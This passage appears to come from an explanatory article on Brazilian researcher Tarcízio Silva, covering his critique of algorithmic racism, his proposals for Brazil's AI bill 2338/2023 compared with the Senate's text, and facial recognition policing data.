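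The ranking itself is less reliable. Silva's group recruited its 113 respondents through its own networks, so the margin of error for a random sample of Black technologists in Brazil, up to about nine points at that size, doesn't apply. A Black database administrator at a bank who had no contact with activists was much less likely to receive an invitation than someone who already wrote or campaigned about racism. At least two of the researchers, Thiane Neves Barros and Larissa Santiago, also wrote for *Griots e tecnologias digitais*, so the survey and the publishing came partly from the same circle. People in that circle may well care more than other Black technologists about whether anyone reads Black authors.

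The order also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people named erasure as their priority, 25 named artificial intelligence and 22 named state surveillance. Erasure would come first, but facial recognition is a form of artificial intelligence, and a researcher who merged the last two categories would put them first with 47 answers. The real gap may have been too large for this to matter, but the ranking alone doesn't show how large it was.

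These limits don't make the respondents' experience less real. A sample of this kind is good for finding out which problems specialists raise when nobody gives them a list, and a movement can reasonably use it to set its agenda. But it cannot show what share of Black technologists in Brazil feel unheard, or whether they feel that way more often than their white colleagues.

Many respondents also proposed remedies, including more research and data, public policies and funding, and alternative forms of education and communication. Silva concluded that Afro-Brazilians' work in producing, editing and curating knowledge was essential to equality in education and technology.

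## Proposals for AI regulation in Brazil

Silva held his second Mozilla fellowship from 2023 to 2025, as senior fellow in tech policy. According to the Mozilla Foundation, his role was to contribute to Brazil's debates on AI regulation and work with people close to the communities that AI systems affect. He also belonged to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian groups that work on digital rights, meaning human rights as they apply to the internet, data and automated systems. By 2024 he was advising ABONG, the Brazilian association of non-governmental organisations, on AI regulation, though how long he did so is unconfirmed.

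### The AI bill

Brazil's main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence is Bill 2338/2023. It goes back to early 2022, when the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to write a draft. Kalil points out in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* that this was before ChatGPT was released, so the draft did not begin as a reaction to chatbots.

According to Silva and Silva (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil*, none of the commission's 18 members was Black. Anti-racist organisations had to make their case through hearings and written submissions. One of their points was indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. For example, a bank may discriminate in this way if its software has no data on applicants' race but marks down everyone from certain postcodes. Silva told Araújo and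 colleagues that specialists had to press the commission to include the concept, although it was already part of Brazil's constitutional law. A law without it would have missed most of the cases in his own register, because nobody in those cases had told the software to treat Black people worse.

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee on AI, known as CTIA, held hearings and rewrote it, and the full Senate passed it in December 2024. Silva says the committee diluted the bill, and he accuses its vice-chair, a former minister under Jair Bolsonaro, of favouring business. The accusation is his political judgement, but two changes are consistent with it. The committee took social networks' recommendation systems off the list of high-risk uses. The Senate's text also lacks a rule from the 2023 draft that would have made suppliers of high-risk systems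 pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still preparing his report on the bill, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Any bill that the Chamber amends has to go back to the Senate, so Motta had a practical reason to seek agreement.

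By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) says this left companies in a regulatory vacuum, so the delay hurts businesses too. Meanwhile, public debate had moved towards copyright. In August, Congress's Social Communication Council debated whether journalists and other producers should be paid for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its requirement that developers pay rights holders. There is no sign of a vote since then, so Brazil still had no general AI law in early December 2026.

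In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill that would give consumers of AI rights including human review of automated decisions and audits against algorithmic discrimination, as TeleSíntese reported in *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Silva would probably welcome both measures, but a consumer law is poorly suited to limiting police use of cameras.

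### What he asked the Senate for

Silva presented his proposals at a public hearing of the CTIA. The exact date is unconfirmed, but the hearing took place between October 2023, the date of an article linked in his slides, and December 2024, when the committee finished its work.

Silva praised the Senate's AI bill for balancing risk, innovation and rights, but wanted it to cover in more detail what affected people are entitled to know, how much energy AI systems use, and who does the human work of training them.

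His broadest demand was that Brazil's rules be stricter than the European Union's. He argued that poverty, inequality, police violence and weak criminal courts all make a mistaken or abusive system more dangerous in Brazil, and that the country also depends on foreign AI companies. Kalil's idea of regulatory dumping supports this last point, since companies facing tough rules in rich markets may spend their money on safety there and leave poorer countries with weaker protection. Strict rules achieve little if the state can't enforce them, but this is a weaker objection to bans than to complicated duties, because an inspector can more easily see whether a station has a face-matching camera than judge a 200-page assessment of one.

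Silva also wanted "prior justification", which would require anyone introducing a high-risk or very large system to first show that it does not violate rights and that they can control the damage if it goes wrong. For example, a city that wanted software to rank families waiting for public housing would have to show this before ranking anyone. Without such a rule, a family that the software treats unfairly has to discover the unfairness and then prove it.

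He proposed that the supervisory body include groups that represent vulnerable populations, alongside academics, civil society and trade unions. They would take part in decisions, and the body would control its own budget and administration. He did not specify who would choose the representatives, so a government could meet the requirement without changing anything by picking organisations friendly to it.

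Finally, he listed six kinds of AI use that he said the law should prohibit as an unacceptable risk. Silva put physiognomy and phrenology, the old pseudosciences of reading character from faces and skulls, in the same category as software that claims to recognise emotions. "Hot spotting", another term on the list, means concentrating police where crime is expected.

In December 2024, the Senate approved a version that gives Silva part of what he wanted. It is the most recent text that either house has approved, and the Chamber may still change it.

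| Silva's demand | The Senate's text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules than the EU's | Stricter on predicting who will commit crimes, looser on live facial recognition | Mixed |
| Justification before use | Requires an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems | Partly met |
| Affected groups on the supervisory body | Puts the data protection authority in charge and relies mainly on consultation | Largely unmet |
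| Ban on facial recognition and other biometric identification in public space or at scale | Bans live remote identification in public, with exceptions that include carrying out arrest warrants | Largely unmet |
| Ban on emotion recognition, physiognomy and phrenology | Treats biometric emotion recognition as high-risk but legal | Unmet |
| Ban on predictive policing and hot spotting | Bans predicting crime from a person's traits or past behaviour, but not forecasts about places | Partly met |
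| Ban on psychometric manipulation and behavioural models for marketing | Bans inducing people to act in ways that harm health, safety or basic rights | Partly met |
| Ban on pricing and other discrimination based on emotional states | Contains no specific ban | Unmet |
| Ban on tracking workers and predicting their behaviour | Treats software that evaluates workers as high-risk but legal | Unmet |

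The exception for arrest warrants weakens his proposals the most, because Brazilian police use facial recognition cameras mainly to find people with outstanding warrants. It is also broader than the EU's exception, which lets police use live facial recognition to look for suspects only if the crime is on a list of serious offences. The Senate went further than the EU on crime prediction, since the EU bans assessing a person's risk of offending only when the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

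### Facial recognition in public space

When Araújo and colleagues asked which of the book's examples best showed the effect of algorithmic racism on Black people's daily lives, Silva chose the rush to put facial recognition in public spaces. He objects even to accurate systems because police stop the people they match, and by his figure Brazilian police kill more than 6,000 people a year. A match can therefore seriously endanger someone wanted for a minor offence, or someone misidentified who is not wanted at all.

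He also thinks the cameras keep spreading, despite a decade of evidence of their problems, because governments and the white managerial middle class see them as a way to control and segregate people they consider undesirable.

The point about policing is stronger than the point about motives, which is hard to test because a governor may buy cameras out of prejudice, to look tough before an election, or in the honest belief that they catch murderers. Silva does not blame the right alone. His home state, Bahia, led other states in adopting facial recognition under the centre-left Workers' Party, and he says its inefficient system set a precedent for hundreds of projects elsewhere. The newspaper *Folha de Pernambuco* reported in 2023 that facial recognition was present in every Brazilian state.

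Police and state governments answer that the cameras find people whom judges have already ordered arrested, in crowds that officers could not search by eye. At Salvador's Carnival in 2019, for example, Bahia's system identified a man wanted for murder who was in costume.

The results were worse at another Bahian festival that year, in Feira de Santana, where the system scanned about 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. Police carried out 18 warrants and arrested 15 people, so fewer than 4% of the alerts led to either outcome. Some of the others may have been correct matches that officers failed to follow up. The alerts amounted to only 0.07% of the faces scanned, but because hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted, a system can be wrong about very few passers-by and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

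The Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a Brazilian network that monitors public security, counted 151 arrests through facial recognition between March and October 2019. About 90% of the people whose race was known were Black. The disparity is real but smaller than a comparison with Brazil as a whole suggests, because about half of the arrests were in Bahia, where roughly 80% of the population is Black.

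Face-matching software has improved since 2019, so the figures would probably be better today. Silva's most serious critics accept that Brazilian policing is violent, but conclude that the country should reform the police, require a judge's permission and keep the cameras. Silva's position makes sense if one doubts that such safeguards will hold, and the police's record gives him good reason to. But a ban would clearly leave some people wanted for murder free for longer.

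### Impact assessments and strict liability

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study, before or during a system's use, of the harm it may do to people's rights. Silva regards it as one of the simplest protections in the bill. He told Araújo and colleagues that by 2025 lobbyists for large technology companies and Brazilian business were attacking even these assessments, along with public participation and provisions that follow from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil has adopted.

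Businesses usually object that assessments are slow and expensive, burden small firms most, and may expose trade secrets. Silva responds first by pointing to the state's obligations. In 2020 Tendayi Achiume, then the UN's special rapporteur on racism, recommended that public authorities complete a human rights assessment before adopting AI systems, involve marginalised racial and ethnic groups in it, and use only systems that outsiders can audit. Silva adds that the state is one of the largest buyers of technology in many fields and can set the standard for what it buys. He thinks it often pays inflated prices for showy products that don't work.

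This is convincing for public contracts, where taxpayers are entitled to know what they are paying for. It is less convincing for a small private company, although the Senate's text helps by requiring the assessment only for high-risk systems. The bigger weakness is that a company assessing its own product has a strong incentive to find it safe. Silva's demand for independent supervision and the involvement of affected groups partly addresses this.

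Under strict liability, a company must compensate people harmed by its product even if it meant no harm and took reasonable care. If a new refrigerator catches fire, for example, the owner does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Silva argues that the same principle should "naturally" apply to services based on algorithms, and says much of the private sector's lobbying aimed to defeat this argument.

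The business argument against Silva's position is that a developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model, and may keep useful products off the market if it has to pay for their misuse. Silva replies that Brazilian consumer law already works this way. That answers the objection that the rule is dangerously new, but it doesn't settle how to divide liability between the developer, the seller and the organisation that used the system. The 2023 draft sensibly made each liable according to its part in the harm.

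Under the Senate's text, consumer law still covers consumers, while other cases fall under the ordinary civil code, with judges able to shift the burden of proof. The change matters most to people who are not consumers. For example, a woman whose job application is rejected by screening software is not the software company's customer, so she may now have to argue with the company about fault.

### The submission to the United Nations

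In 2024 Silva and Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva, head of research at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society in Belo Horizonte, edited a report by twelve Brazilian specialists for the UN. It was for Ashwini K.P., Achiume's successor as special rapporteur, who was preparing a study of AI and racial discrimination. Several contributors, including Taís Oliveira, Thiane Neves Barros and Juliane Cintra, had worked with Tarcízio Silva before.

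Besides algorithms, the report's eight chapters cover subjects including the lack of diversity in technology, hate speech, data protection, digital policy in the Amazon and facial recognition. In the first, Ana Bárbara Gomes Pereira argues that AI cannot benefit people who are barely online. She cites a survey in which Brazilians in the lower income classes had internet access only until the 23rd of each month. Among Black people in those classes, 42% could use only apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook that do not count towards their data allowance, compared with 38% of the others.

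The gap of four percentage points is small, and within this group class explains more of the problem than race does. Geography appears to matter even more. Pereira reports 49 mobile antennas per square kilometre in Itaim Bibi, a rich district of São Paulo, and 0.02 in Marsilac, on the city's southern edge. Marsilac is largely rural, so population explains part of that difference. Pereira also cites a study of 29 quilombola communities, which were founded by people who had escaped slavery. During the pandemic, 22 of them received no government guidance on protecting themselves from the coronavirus.

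In their introduction, Silva and Silva list signs that the Brazilian government had begun to pay attention to algorithmic discrimination. The presidential message on the national plan for 2024 to 2027 and a federal programme for Black youth both mention discrimination embedded in algorithms. They also note the contradiction that parties from right to left support facial recognition in the streets. Neither document stopped the use of any of these cameras.

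Ashwini presented her study to the Human Rights Council in mid-2024. It is unconfirmed whether she used the Brazilian report.

### Rejecting the companies

By 2025 Silva had less faith in legislation. He still told Araújo and colleagues that regulation, combined with audits, education and refusal, could bring some progress, but said its effect depends on enforcement, evidence, public pressure and the courts. These doubts are the background to his remark that the book had been too mild.

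In the short term, Silva proposes that communities in exploited regions reject big technology companies and seek international support for breaking up firms such as Microsoft, IBM and Google. As a more immediate step, he asks Brazilian researchers to oppose the companies' lobbying in universities and the public sector. One of his examples is that people have to use Microsoft Teams to join online meetings with a federal ministry about digital policy.

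Congress is considering something much weaker than a break-up. In early December 2026 the Chamber passed a competition bill that could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special rules, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026). The Senate has yet to vote on it. The bill, PL 4675/2025, was proposed by the government and imposes competition and transparency duties, as Bahia Notícias explained in *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo*. Rejecting big tech companies is also difficult in practice, even for their critics. Mozilla, whose foundation gave Silva both his fellowships, gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

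Silva's doubts about an "anti-racist ChatGPT" combine two claims that need separate answers. One is that the technology does not work well. He described machine learning at scale as full of absurd and discriminatory errors, and said it is sold on its future promise because it "cannot prove itself today". The interviewers submitted the text in July 2025. The AI systems of 2026 write professional software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the claim that they do not work is no longer a convincing reason to oppose them.

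Silva's other claim, about power and discrimination, does not depend on the first. He says that social media platforms, biometric surveillance and large language models built to replace workers cannot be "decolonised", because they serve private profit or state control. He is more hopeful about community internet networks, African researchers' work on languages with little digital text, and systems that specialists build and control for public purposes. "Cannot" is too strong, since a public hospital or a small African research group can adapt an openly available language model for its own ends. But a system that works well can still sort people unfairly, and governments and employers will hand it more decisions because it works well. Silva's questions about who chooses the technology's uses and who can refuse them therefore become more important as the technology improves.
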